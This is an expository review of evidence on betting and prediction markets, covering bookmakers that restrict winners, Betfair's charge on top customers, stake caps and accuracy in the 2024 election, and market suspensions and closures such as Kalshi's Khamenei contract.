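Grant and colleagues come closer to an answer by comparing two types of bookmaker in European football. The British bookmakers Ladbrokes, William Hill, Bet365 and Stan James restrict customers who win and seldom change their odds. Pinnacle, SBOBet and 188Bet, which the researchers group with the Asian betting industry, restrict few customers and change their odds often. SBOBet changed its odds an average of 5.4 times per match in the 24 hours before kick-off, compared with 0.8 times for Ladbrokes.

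The open bookmakers can afford to accept skilled customers because they use the bets as information. Pinnacle has explained its policy by saying, "We need sharp players to help tighten our odds" ("sharp" means skilled). When a skilled customer bets on one team, Pinnacle lowers that team's odds and raises the other's. It may lose that bet, but it stops offering the mistaken odds to everyone else, and the new odds attract bets on the other team. Its margin was only about 2% on football, so it depends on a large volume of bets.

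The researchers looked for matches on which the two types disagreed enough for a customer to make a certain profit, which traders call arbitrage. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.10 on a team to win and another offers 2.00 on the same team not to win. A customer who bets $48.78 with the first and $51.22 with the second stakes $100 and collects about $102.44 whatever happens.

A computer program collected odds from the seven bookmakers for 2,132 matches in six national leagues during the 2012–13 season. It recorded them within two hours of kick-off and within 30 seconds of one another, so a customer could have placed all the bets at once. For each match, an optimisation method called linear programming then searched 13 types of bet for the combination of stakes that gave the highest equal profit whether the match ended in a home win, a draw or an away win.

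The search found arbitrage opportunities in 545 matches, about a quarter of the total, with an average profit of 1.38%. In 51% of those cases, the best odds on the favourite came from a restrictive bookmaker and the best odds on the weaker team from an open one. In another 33%, it was the other way round. In only 16% did the best odds on both teams come from bookmakers of the same type. Similarly, an earlier study of 12,782 matches by Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch found arbitrage opportunities among bookmakers in 0.8% of matches, but in 19.2% once the exchange Betfair was included.

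Normally, people who chase these profits bring the prices together. Here they mostly cannot, because the restrictive bookmaker soon cuts their stakes, so the price gap can last. The errors also seem to have been in the restrictive bookmakers' odds. Grant and colleagues calculated the returns on the bets in these combinations, staked so that every winning bet would earn the same amount. The bets at restrictive bookmakers gained about 4 cents per dollar staked, while those at open ones lost 4.7 cents, close to the loss a random bettor would expect there.

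Much of the disagreement, however, comes from Stan James, which often offered unusual odds. Without it, the number of arbitrage opportunities falls to fewer than 300. Bet365 and William Hill were just as willing to restrict winners, but their odds rarely appeared in the arbitrage combinations.

The average loss of accuracy was tiny. The researchers measured it on 6,396 matches over three seasons using pseudo-R², which is 0 for odds no better than guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts. The restrictive bookmakers averaged 0.110 and the open ones 0.111. If guessing means giving each of the three results an equal chance (33.33%), the restrictive bookmakers gave the actual result a probability of about 37.60% in a typical match, and the open ones about 37.66%. These figures adjust for each bookmaker's tendency to underrate favourites, which was strongest at SBOBet and Ladbrokes and almost absent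 at Pinnacle. Grant and colleagues think even this gap could matter to a bettor's profits, but it is too small for a reader who wants a forecast to notice.

Copying is a likely reason for the similarity, since anyone can see the open bookmakers' odds. Bet365's odds were more closely correlated with Pinnacle's than with those of any other restrictive bookmaker. But the study did not observe any copying, and two firms that read the same team news and use similar models would also produce similar odds. The study argues that the restrictive bookmakers could have matched the open ones exactly if accuracy had been their only aim, and that they set different odds partly for marketing reasons.

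### What happened when Betfair taxed its best customers

The football study compares firms that differ in many ways besides their treatment of winners. Brown (2014), in *The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets*, instead used a sudden change at a single venue, Betfair, which takes a commission from the winner of each bet. From 2008 Betfair had required profitable customers who had bet on more than 250 events to pay at least 20% of their profits in charges. On 20 June 2011 it introduced a much higher charge for the most successful customers.

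The new charge applied to customers who met three conditions. They had made more than £250,000 over the life of their account, had bet in more than 1,000 markets, and had paid less than 40% of their profits in commission. To avoid penalising someone for one lucky win, Betfair left out any market that had produced more than half of a customer's profits. The rate on future profits depended on how much commission the customer had already paid:

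| Commission paid so far, as a share of profits | Charge on future profits |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | 40% |
| 5% to 10% | 50% |
| Less than 5% | 60% |

Betfair estimated that about 0.1% of its customers would have to pay. If these customers supplied much of the information in its odds, the odds should have become less accurate once some of them left. Brown tested this on 11,307 horse races in Britain and Ireland in 2011, 5,268 before the change and 6,039 after it. Brown also looked at bookmakers' odds on the same races to check whether the races themselves had become harder to predict.

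Brown had no data on individual accounts and so had to infer that some of these customers left. Odds should rise when fewer informed traders are betting, and Betfair's average odds rose from 49 to 55 after the change, while the bookmakers' average barely moved. This evidence is fairly indirect because horses with almost no chance strongly affect the average.

The odds at both venues became slightly worse forecasts. Betfair's pseudo-R² fell from 0.145 to 0.138, and the bookmakers' from 0.133 to 0.128. Betfair's fell by 0.0016 more than the bookmakers', about an eighth of its previous lead over them. When Brown calculated the statistic day by day, the extra fall was 0.0024 with a standard error of 0.0087, far too small to distinguish from chance.

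This result is weaker evidence of no harm than it first appears. The standard error is so large that the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of about 0.015 to a fall of 0.019. A fall of 0.019 would more than wipe out Betfair's lead of about 0.012 over the bookmakers. The calculation also treated the two venues' results on the same day as independent, although both depend on the same races. Comparing the venues race by race would probably have given a more precise answer.

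Copying could also hide a loss of information, since bookmakers that follow Betfair's odds would lose it too. Brown's check on a later period makes this less likely. In 5,340 races between December 2011 and June 2012, with the charge still in force, the pseudo-R² was 0.145 for Betfair and 0.134 for the bookmakers, both almost exactly the same as in the first half of 2011. The fall in between was therefore probably due to the races, and the odds don't seem to have lost much information when customers who needed a few months to leave had gone.

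Betfair's odds may even have become more accurate for weekend races, where their pseudo-R² rose after the change while the bookmakers' fell. Brown suggests that other bettors have more reason to study the races once the strongest customers leave. None of these differences between types of race was statistically significant.

The charge was also milder than a bookmaker's limits. Someone who made £1,000 a week could still keep £400 to £600 of it, so a profitable bet remained profitable, whereas a customer with a stake factor of 0.01 would be left with about £10. The charge also affected fewer people. Brown cites two earlier estimates that about 2% of people who bet on British racing are insiders, so the 0.1% who were charged would be only a twentieth of them, although the biggest winners surely bet more than the rest. British bookmakers restrict 4.31% of accounts. The experiment shows that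 a market with many informed customers can do without a few of the best, but not that it could do without nearly all of them.

### Does any venue play this role for AI?

In major sports, when one bookmaker restricts a winning bettor, the bettor's information mostly moves to other bookmakers and exchanges. All the bettors Podesta and Thomas interviewed had been restricted by Australian bookmakers but not by Betfair's exchange, and all but one also had accounts with offshore firms, most often Pinnacle. Their knowledge could still affect the odds at these venues, and the bookmakers that had restricted them could see those odds for free. If every bookmaker restricted winners and no exchange existed, odds could lose much more accuracy than either study found.

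Copying odds also requires the open venue to offer the same bet. Australian bookmakers said that small markets are one of the reasons they limit stakes, and some restrictive bookmakers promote unusual bets, such as which player will score first. These bets may have no busy open market to copy from. Grant and colleagues studied major football leagues and Brown studied British and Irish racing, so neither study shows how accurate odds are on obscure events.

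Questions about AI look like obscure events in this respect, but they trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, which are exchanges and have little commercial reason to turn away successful traders. A skilled outsider who keeps winning on AI contracts there should face no equivalent of a stake factor. Account restrictions are therefore probably a minor problem for AI prices compared with sports betting.

Pinnacle, though, can welcome skilled customers because it also has many other customers, and the skilled ones can win the money the others lose. In a market as small as Kalshi's contract on a pause in AI research, a trader who knew the answer would be free to bet but could win little. Other venues can therefore learn very little by copying prices from a market that small, even if it is open to everyone.

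Even where there is more money, the contracts on different venues often don't match. Polymarket's contract on the best AI model and Kalshi's coding contract follow different rankings, which different companies may lead, so a trader cannot simply buy on one venue and sell on the other when the prices differ. A restrictive football bookmaker can check its odds against several large firms that price the same match, but there is often no busier market to check the price of a thinly traded AI contract against.

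## Do caps on stakes make election prices less accurate?

Elections are a good place to test how stake caps affect accuracy, because in 2024 several venues with very different caps priced the same presidential race at the same time.

### The capped and uncapped venues

The Iowa Electronic Markets capped each trader's total investment at $500. PredictIt's cap was $850 per contract for years before it rose to $3,500. Both venues relied on no-action letters, in which CFTC staff say they will not recommend legal action against a venue that meets certain conditions. The caps suited small academic projects because they limited how much anyone could lose.

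Iowa's record suggests that a market can produce useful prices under a tight cap. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites a study in which Iowa's forecasts beat opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Polls are a weak benchmark because they measure present opinion rather than forecast the result. Crane and Strumpf trace the usual explanation to a 1992 paper on Iowa's 1988 market, which only members of the university could join. On this account, most traders misjudge the race, but a few active and unbiased ones set the price. The $500 cap may have left them enough money to do so because everyone else was trading small sums too. The effect of a cap depends on how much an informed trader may stake compared with the other traders.

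Other venues allow much larger stakes. Betfair has no position limits, according to *Coalition for Political Forecasting response to CFTC's request for public comments* (Chougule, Pidot and Sia, 2023), a letter from a group that campaigns for looser rules on political betting. In 2023 Kalshi proposed limiting individuals to $125,000 on contracts about control of Congress, or $250,000 if they had a financial risk to insure against. Kalshi began listing election contracts in October 2024 and, according to Smart and colleagues, said within days that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. Some contracts on the newer venues have limits, but these can be millions of dollars, so few traders reach them.

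### Scores in the 2024 presidential race

Crane and Strumpf compared five market forecasts with three models based on opinion polls. They calculated a Brier score (lower is better) for the chance each forecast gave Donald Trump on each day from 7 October to 5 November 2024, then averaged the daily scores.

| Forecaster | Type | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Uncapped exchange | 0.166 |
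| Betfair | Uncapped exchange | 0.176 |
| British bookmakers | Median of about two dozen firms | 0.179 |
| Kalshi | Uncapped exchange | 0.185 |
| PredictIt | Exchange with $850 cap | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin | Poll-based model | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | Poll-based model | 0.252 |
| The Economist | Poll-based model | 0.252 |

PredictIt did worse than every other market but better than every poll-based model. Although the bookmakers limit winning customers, they did about as well as the exchanges, probably because they could copy the exchanges' prices. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, estimated where lasting price changes first appeared among nine betting venues during the same race. They attribute nearly 85% of this price leadership to Polymarket and Betfair together.

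The table is weak evidence against caps because it covers only one event. Because Trump won, each day's score was (1 − p)², where p was the chance the forecaster gave him. The forecasters who gave him the highest chance therefore scored best. Polymarket gave him 59.5% on average, Kalshi about 57%, PredictIt 53% and the models 50–51%. If Kamala Harris had won after the same month of prices, PredictIt would have scored about 0.28, Kalshi 0.33 and Polymarket 0.36, and the poll-based models would have scored best.

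One election is weak evidence about which price was right. PredictIt's average of 53% was the better forecast if Trump's real chance was below about 56%, and Polymarket's average of 59.5% was better if it was above that. A Trump victory was only 1.12 times as likely at a 59.5% chance as at a 53% chance.

State races add less evidence than their number suggests, because a national shift in opinion affects all of them. Trump won all seven battleground states, so a market could also score better there simply by favouring him more. PredictIt listed two of these states, Georgia and Wisconsin, and scored 0.193 on them, against 0.182 for Kalshi on the same days. However, Betfair, which had no cap, did no better than PredictIt there. It scored 0.120 in Georgia and 0.265 in Wisconsin, against PredictIt's 0.125 and 0.261. In the two Senate races that PredictIt listed, it practically tied with Kalshi,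 scoring 0.119 to Kalshi's 0.117.

The national gap between PredictIt and Kalshi was about four percentage points. Polymarket and Kalshi had no comparable cap, yet their prices differed by 2.4 points on average. Much of PredictIt's difference from the other markets could therefore be ordinary price variation between venues.

### Separating the cap from the fees

PredictIt also charged higher fees than the other venues, and fees can distort prices even without a cap. Sethi (2016) noted that during the 2016 campaign, PredictIt's latest prices for the Democrat, the Republican and anyone else to become president added up to 108%. A trader could buy "no" on all three outcomes for $1.96. Two of the three contracts were certain to pay, so the bundle would return $2. PredictIt required traders to put up only their worst-case loss, so without fees the trade would have tied up no money. Sethi adds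 that such prices would never appear on the Iowa markets. Iowa had the tighter cap, so PredictIt's fees are the likelier reason that nobody corrected these prices.

The two restrictions probably reinforced each other in 2024. At the monthly average prices, a trader could have bought Trump at 53 cents on PredictIt and Harris at 40.5 cents on Polymarket, paying 93.5 cents for a pair that was certain to pay $1. The $850 cap limited the trader to about 1,600 pairs and a profit of $104. If PredictIt took 10% of winnings, the fee would have cut the profit to about $29 when Trump won. The actual profit would have been lower still, because the 53-cent price is one that Crane and Strumpf scaled down so that the two candidates' chances added up to 100%. Thousands of people would have needed to make this trade to close the gap, and few would have done so for $29 or less.

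Contracts on near-certain events show the same problem. Someone who buys at 97 cents with $850 can earn only $26 before fees, so the price tends to stay too low. Crane and Strumpf describe an earlier analysis of the 2020 election in which betting on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts against PredictIt's prices made money only on these contracts. Despite its cap, PredictIt was more accurate than FiveThirtyEight in contests where the result was in doubt.

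PredictIt's prices were strangest after the 2020 vote, when traders kept betting that Trump would stay in office even though he had lost. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* rejects the explanation that they were sensibly allowing a 10% chance that his legal challenges would succeed, because it doesn't fit PredictIt's prices on the size of Biden's win. Chougule and colleagues blame the cap on stakes. The average first deposit on PredictIt was $216, and they argue that larger traders could not bet enough to correct the mistakes of the many small ones. On Betfair, the ten largest bets were all on Biden, and at least seven of them exceeded $400,000.

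That comparison is weaker than it looks. Chougule and colleagues say the big Betfair customers profited from mispriced odds, so odds on the uncapped exchange were also wrong, at least for a while. They do not report how quickly prices recovered at either venue.

Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz directly studies the cap's effect on prices in a 2026 working paper, *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*. Crane and Strumpf cite the paper on this question but do not report its estimates.

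### Who sets the price on an uncapped exchange

Crane and Strumpf mainly study whether traders' politics distort election prices. Kalshi gave them records, with names removed, of every trade in its election markets from 4 October to 5 November 2024. Purchases in that period totaled $338 million.

The records do not include party membership, so Crane and Strumpf inferred it from each trader's home zip code. A trader from an area that voted 80% for Trump and 20% for Harris counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. The partisan gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of their money that Republican and Democratic traders put on Republican victories.

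| Trades placed | Share of traders | Share of volume | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 6.9 |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 4.5 |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | −0.2 |

Occasional traders leaned towards their own side, but those who placed more than 100 trades did not, and they supplied nearly all the volume. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris in the main presidential contracts and lost the most per dollar traded, 56 cents. The 0.2% of traders with more than 5,000 trades put 64% on Trump and made a small profit.

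Some frequent traders may have been politically biased despite the group's partisan gap of zero. About four-fifths of the group's volume came from people who held positions on both sides of the presidential contracts. These traders mostly make money from price differences, so their trades would show little political preference whatever they believed. Frequent traders who bet mainly on one side still had a partisan gap of 4.8 points. Heavy trading doesn't seem to remove political bias from everyone, but the biased traders supplied too little of the money to affect the price much.

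Under a tight cap, frequent traders can't outweigh the others in this way. Crane and Strumpf tested this with records of 962 PredictIt users who bet on the 2016 race between Trump and Hillary Clinton. Trump shares made up 58% of those bought by registered Republicans and 36% of those bought by registered Democrats, a gap of 22 points. The gap for all Kalshi traders was 0.6 points.

These gaps are not directly comparable because party registration identifies a person's politics much better than a zip code does, so the Kalshi method understates the true gap. Crane and Strumpf therefore also looked only at zip codes where one party won more than 75% of the vote. There the gap was 31 points among people who had traded once but still about zero among those with more than 100 trades, so the difference between the venues is probably real. However, the PredictIt figure depends on only 239 registered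 Democrats and Republicans, and the data combine a whole campaign of purchases, so they cannot show whether PredictIt's busiest traders were also less partisan.

A price can be right despite a partisan gap. If equally rich Democrats and Republicans each overrate their own candidate by five points, their errors cancel. PredictIt priced Trump at 22 cents the day before he won in 2016, but one result can't show whether that was too low.

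Kalshi has a commercial interest in evidence that election markets are accurate, and outsiders cannot check the trading records it supplied. The Brier score comparison is easier to check because it uses published prices and forecasts. All the Kalshi evidence comes from the last month of one campaign, when forecasts of every kind tend to be most accurate.

### Uncapped markets with little money

Kalshi's prices were much less accurate for races for the House of Representatives. It opened contracts on 24 districts on 31 October 2024, six days before the election. Crane and Strumpf found that its prices scored 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% in every race. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 and was more accurate in 20 of the 24 districts. Polymarket did no better than Kalshi on the 16 districts it listed.

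A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight and bought one contract in each district every day would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. No cap prevented anyone from staking far more on the same forecasts. But the 24 district markets attracted only $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 each, compared with $10 million for 19 Senate races. Anyone trying to place a large bet would have found few people to bet against. This fits Kyle's model, in which informed traders have little reason to join a market with few casual ones.

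Other evidence suggests the same. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sethi, Seager and colleagues, compared three statistical models with a prediction market in the November 2024 elections. According to Crane and Strumpf, some of those models beat the market in less prominent races.

Thin markets can still be accurate. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* reports that in most political contracts the gap between buying and selling prices is more than 20% of the price. It argues that some of these markets have little trading because their prices are already right, so nobody can profit by changing them. It also cites accurate forecasts from markets with only 20 to 60 participants. The House contracts' poor results may have been bad luck, since six days of related races provide little evidence. Crane and Strumpf accept that their sample is too small to rule this out.

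### A study that ranks the capped venue first

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) reached a very different result from the same election, using more than 2,500 political markets on the Iowa exchange, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

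Roughly, a market predicts better than chance if its price is above 50 cents for something that happens or below 50 cents for something that does not. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), by a colleague of the researchers, explains that the venues list very different markets. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offer niche bets, such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate will say a certain word in a speech, and these were the least accurate.

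Part of PredictIt's lead therefore comes from the questions it lists. When Clinton and Huang compared markets of the same type, the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket was no longer statistically significant. PredictIt remained ahead of both, which is some of the best evidence that a cap need not make prices less accurate. But questions of the same type can differ in difficulty. "Who will win the seat?" is easy to answer in a district that one party always wins and very hard in a close one, so a venue that lists more safe seats would look more accurate even in a comparison within one type.

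The studies also use different measures. The share of correct calls doesn't reflect how strongly a price favored an outcome. If nine of ten events happen, a venue that priced all ten at 51 cents and one that priced them all at 90 cents are both right 90% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.242 and 0.090. Polymarket's 59.5% for Trump and PredictIt's 53% would both count as correct, but the venues' Brier scores for the month were 0.166 and 0.219.

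Under the theory, a cap pulls the price towards the casual traders' beliefs. A price that falls from 80 to 65 cents loses much of its information but still favours the same candidate. A cap could therefore make prices less accurate without reducing the share of correct calls, so a test based on that share could miss the harm.

The studies also measured accuracy at different times. Crane and Strumpf averaged scores over the last month, while Clinton and Huang used the day before the results, when PredictIt's traders had already seen the final polls and weeks of prices from other venues. The results are therefore compatible, because PredictIt's prices may have pointed to the right outcome on a high share of its own questions and still have given a less accurate probability in the main race.

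Clinton and Huang also found that identical contracts had different prices on different venues and that daily price changes were only weakly related. According to Good Authority, the prices for Harris and Trump failed to add up to $1 on 62 of the last 65 days of the race. The gaps widened in the final two weeks, when the most money was available to close them. Some were perhaps too small to cover the cost of trading, but the gaps still show that lifting caps doesn't by itself make traders bring prices together. After accounting for the type of question, busier markets were no more accurate than quiet ones.

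### What a decisive comparison would need

The obvious test is to score the prices of the same contracts at the same moments on capped and uncapped venues. The contracts would need identical rules for deciding the outcome, and the test would have to cover several elections so that one candidate's victory could not determine which type of venue ranked as more accurate.

Showing that a cap makes prices less accurate takes a very large number of contests if the price gap is small. Suppose the uncapped price is exactly right and the capped price differs from it by d, in contests with about a 50% chance. The capped venue's Brier score will be worse by d² on average, but chance moves the difference in a single contest by about d in either direction. The average difference is therefore twice the typical effect of chance on that average only after (2/d)² independent contests. That is 2,500 contests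 for PredictIt's four-point gap from Kalshi (d = 0.04), and 100 for a 20-point gap (d = 0.2) like those in the earlier worked examples.

A quicker test would be to see which price moves when two venues disagree. If PredictIt's price regularly moves towards Polymarket's while Polymarket's stays where it is, Polymarket had the information first. This is quicker for the same reason that comparing a bettor's odds with the closing odds identifies skill sooner than profits do. Aktuğ and Torul use methods of this kind, and their results favour the large exchanges. But Polymarket and Betfair differ from other venues in size, fame and opening hours as well as in their rules on stakes, so these results don't prove that a cap would have removed their lead.

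PredictIt's change of rules can't fully separate the effect of its cap from these differences, because it raised the cap and dropped its limit on the number of traders at around the same time. If the cap had been distorting prices, PredictIt's disagreements with Kalshi and Polymarket should have shrunk afterwards, but dropping the trader limit could also have shrunk them. A venue could test the effect more clearly by randomly assigning different caps to similar contracts. It would have to choose questions that no other venue listed, because traders could otherwise use prices elsewhere to supply the information that the cap kept out.

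### Large traders and the case for caps

The best argument for a cap is that one rich trader can move a price without having any useful information. Smart and colleagues add that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from Iowa and PredictIt, where strict limits prevented any one trader from doing this. The accuracy of those small, capped markets may not carry over to markets that accept bets of tens of millions of dollars.

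Older markets provide some reassurance. Crane and Strumpf describe the open betting on presidential elections in New York between 1884 and 1940, which had no cap on stakes. In 1900 individuals bet $10,000 each, about $400,000 in 2026 money. The favourite won every election in that period but one. Many of these races were probably easy to call, though, and picking the winner is weak evidence that the odds were right. Bettors were also less anonymous than today's because newspapers printed their names and stakes, which would have made it harder to manipulate the odds in secret.

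The French trader who bet heavily on Trump in 2024 is the main modern example. In the final month, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above those of Betfair and the bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of this difference the trader caused. If the other venues copied Polymarket, the trader's total effect on prices may have been larger than the gap.

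The trader had reportedly paid for private polls, and a cap of $850 would have kept almost all of the information in them out of the price. But an equally large bet based on worthless polls would have moved the price just as far, and other traders couldn't have told the difference in October 2024. This case shows that a large, suspicious bet can be informed, but not that most are.

People do try to manipulate prices. Free Systems' *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* recounts a 2012 attempt to move Mitt Romney's price on Intrade, which other traders quickly corrected. Chougule and colleagues say that the insiders they have seen manipulating prices were trying to make an underdog look more popular, usually in markets with little money. This can be cheap publicity. It may become more tempting because, according to Good Authority, CNN and CNBC agreed in 2025 to show Kalshi's prices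 to their audiences.

Ordinary large trades could also make prices worse. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) links large political trades on Kalshi with prices that are too close to 50 cents, which makes likely events look less certain than they are, but this link doesn't show that the trades caused the error. The paper mentions position limits and higher fees for large trades as possible remedies but concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend either, since large trades may also contain information.

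A cap probably protects a price most when the market is new. Nechepurenko cites an estimate that the effect of a given order on Polymarket's 2024 presidential price fell more than tenfold as the election approached, so a biased trader could have moved the price with far less money early in the campaign than in November. A venue could set a low cap that rises as trading grows, to limit early manipulation without blocking large, well-informed bets later. But early prices would then reflect less research, and that is when a forecast is most useful.

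Even a strict cap gives little protection to a very small market. Kalshi's House contracts attracted less than $10,000 each, so a dozen campaign volunteers staking $850 apiece could have matched all the other money in a district. A cap also has to apply to people, not just accounts. The French trader used several accounts, so a cap per account would have limited him only if Polymarket had worked out that they were all his.

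## What is lost when a market is suspended, closed or moved abroad?

A suspended or closed market no longer has a price, while a capped market still has one, even if it is less accurate. A market that moves abroad loses some of its traders.

### Why venues stop taking bets

During a football match, Betfair stops betting and cancels all standing offers after every goal, penalty and red card (Clegg, Song and Cartlidge, 2026, *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*). It does this because people in the stadium see a goal before people watching a delayed broadcast. The Gambling Commission's *in play or in running betting* describes "courtsiding", in which a spectator uses this head start to bet or passes the news to someone who will.

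Suppose a team's contract trades at 40 cents and a market maker is offering 1,000 contracts at 41 cents when a goal raises the fair price to 70 cents. A spectator who buys them all before the market maker reacts gains $290 at the market maker's expense. Market makers who expected such losses would charge more for the whole match, so brief suspensions probably make the rest of the betting cheaper.

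The suspension is a signal, though a vague one. Suppose a goal would move the home team's chance of winning from 45% to either 70% or 20%, and both teams are equally likely to have scored. Someone who sees only that betting has stopped knows that 45% is out of date, but not whether to raise or lower it. There may not even have been a goal. *betstart and betstop*, the data supplier Sportradar's list of reasons for stopping bets, includes a possible goal, red card or penalty, but also "scout lost", which presumably means that Sportradar has lost contact with its observer at the ground.

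Venues also suspend betting when a pattern of bets suggests match-fixing, since taking more bets could mean paying the fixers, and when an outcome is disputed. Polymarket gives people two hours to challenge a proposed result, and Kalshi leaves the decision to a committee. If trading continues during a dispute, the price is partly a forecast of the ruling rather than of the event.

### What a short suspension costs

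The last price before a goal cannot replace the price that is missing while betting is suspended. In *Do Betting Markets Sense a Goal Coming?*, Winkelmann and Deutscher (2025) studied second-by-second odds and stakes at a leading European bookmaker over a full season of Germany's top football league. Neither the odds nor the stakes shifted significantly towards the scoring team just before the first goal. The old price therefore doesn't anticipate the goal, and anyone who relies on it during the suspension is wrong by the goal's full effect.

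Trades just before or after a suspension can also record misleading prices, but such prices are rare. Clegg and colleagues replaced 110 prices (roughly one in a thousand) from the 2024–25 season that differed by at least five percentage points from the prices a minute earlier and a minute later.

Betfair's prices forecast well despite frequent suspensions. Across 280 English Premier League matches, the result that its prices made most likely was correct 69.5% of the time, averaged over every minute of play. The study's own model was correct 68.5% of the time, even though it started from Betfair's prices at kick-off. The study has no comparison with an exchange that stays open through goals, so it cannot show whether suspensions make the prices slightly better or worse.

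A suspension works well for goals because the news is sudden and everyone soon agrees on what happened. Political news often takes longer to interpret. Gerlacher and Cohen describe how Polymarket's price for Kamala Harris rose from about 46% before her debate with Donald Trump on 10 September 2024 to almost 50% the next morning. Polls on the debate take days, so suspending trading overnight would have removed one of the quickest estimates of its effect.

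### A political market that stayed open too long

In early 2026 Kalshi had a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be "out of office" by a set date. He died in air strikes early on Saturday 28 February. Kalshi does not want people to profit from a death, so its rules said that if he left office only because he died, the contract would pay the last price before his death instead of $1.

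This rule changes what the price means. Let r be the chance that he leaves office alive and d the chance that he dies in office. The contract pays $1 in the first case, its own earlier price p in the second and nothing otherwise, so a fair price satisfies

p = r + d × p, which gives p = r / (1 − d)

If Khamenei has a 30% chance of dying and a 7% chance of leaving office alive, the fair price is 10 cents, although his total chance of leaving office is 37%. The last price before his death was 39.5 cents, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*. If traders had understood the rule, that price would mean they gave him a 39.5% chance of losing office if he survived, which seems very high. More likely, many thought they were betting on his departure by any means.

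Kalshi set the cutoff at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time but did not pause trading until about 2:59 p.m., nearly 14 hours later, according to Crypto News Australia's *Kalshi Faces Backlash After $50M Market on Khamenei’s Death Sparks Rule Dispute*. During those hours, InGame reports, Kalshi listed the market on its front page and posted that the odds of Khamenei's removal had reached 68%. He was already dead, so the price of 68 cents matched neither the 100% chance that he was out of office nor the 39.5 cents the contract was worth under the rule.

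Kalshi also published a clarification that the contract would settle at the last price after "confirmed reports" of his death. InGame points out that traders could then apparently influence their payout by trading before confirmation. In the end, Kalshi settled at the price before his death and refunded fees and later trades. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts trading before the halt at about $21.7 million and reports that Kalshi filed a formal version of the rule with the CFTC on 2 March.

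Readers would have lost no information if the market had been suspended earlier, because the price after the strikes mostly measured confusion about the rules. The price before the strikes already misled anyone who read it as the chance that Khamenei would cease to be Supreme Leader.

### Intrade, PredictIt and Polymarket

Closures last much longer than suspensions, so they should be better evidence of how useful a market's price is. The three best-known cases involve the CFTC, but nobody appears to have published measurements of how they affected trading volume, the gap between buying and selling prices, or accuracy.

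Intrade barred its American customers soon after the 2012 election and closed in March 2013. Sethi recalls in *PredictIt*, a 2022 essay on the expected closure of the market of that name, that Intrade froze accounts and halted withdrawals when it closed. Even with complete records, the effect of losing the Americans would be hard to isolate, because trading on US politics falls after an election anyway. Betfair's prices on the same events over the same months would be the obvious benchmark.

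On 4 August 2022 CFTC staff withdrew the letter that allowed PredictIt to operate and told it to close every contract by 15 February 2023. They accused it of breaking the letter's terms but didn't say which ones. PredictIt stopped opening new markets but still accepted deposits and new customers, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2022). The first thing lost was therefore the prices on questions it would otherwise have listed.

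Sethi explained that the deadline could also distort existing prices. Many contracts concerned the 2024 election, so PredictIt would have to settle them before anyone knew the result. It couldn't reverse the trades, because some traders had already sold their contracts and withdrawn the money. The simplest solution was to pay everyone the last traded price, but traders could then profit by pushing up that price just before the close.

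The deadline would also discourage the trades that normally keep prices consistent. Suppose the prices in a race with three candidates add up to $1.20. Buying "no" on all three costs $1.80 and normally pays $2. If the exchange instead pays the last traded prices and they still add up to $1.20, the trader only gets $1.80 back. If the total has risen to $1.30, the trader gets $1.70 and loses money.

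PredictIt traders, the companies behind the market and several academics sued the CFTC in September 2022. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the closure on 26 January 2023, 20 days before the deadline. In July, Judge Duncan (2023) wrote for the court that the withdrawal was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. One of the plaintiffs, Harry Crane, later worked with Koleman Strumpf on a comparison of the 2024 forecasts. Crane had therefore taken a side on how the CFTC should treat PredictIt, though their ranking doesn't favour PredictIt.

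For almost six months, anyone who bought a 2024 contract on PredictIt had to guess how the exchange would settle it. The surviving prices are little help in judging how much this mattered. Gavin Newsom's contract for the Democratic nomination stood at 20 cents when Sethi wrote and at 21 cents when the court ruled. The threat might have had no effect on the price, or political news over those eleven months might have hidden the effect.

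Closing PredictIt would have removed its detailed markets on state-level politics. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) found that, because of this specialism, few of PredictIt's contracts had an equivalent on another venue. Kalshi did not yet list elections and the Iowa markets were small, so Sethi expected the United States to lose its only comprehensive election market. He thought PredictIt's prices had value even when they looked absurd. Almost a month after the 2020 vote, they still implied a one-in-eight chance of a Trump win, which Sethi regards as an early warning of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

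Polymarket did far better after its clash with the regulator. Its January 2022 settlement with the CFTC required it to pay a $1.4 million fine and move offshore, according to Schwartz (2024), in *Kalshi points to a Trump win*. Gerlacher and Cohen put its 2025 trading volume at over $27 billion, more than Kalshi's $23.8 billion. It was also one of the two venues where lasting price changes in the 2024 presidential race mostly appeared first, although Americans were not supposed to trade on it.

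One possible reason is that foreigners can read the same polls as Americans and pay for their own, as the French trader did. Another is that the block on Americans did not work very well. Gebele and Matthes write that Kalshi and Polymarket had many of the same traders despite the legal separation.

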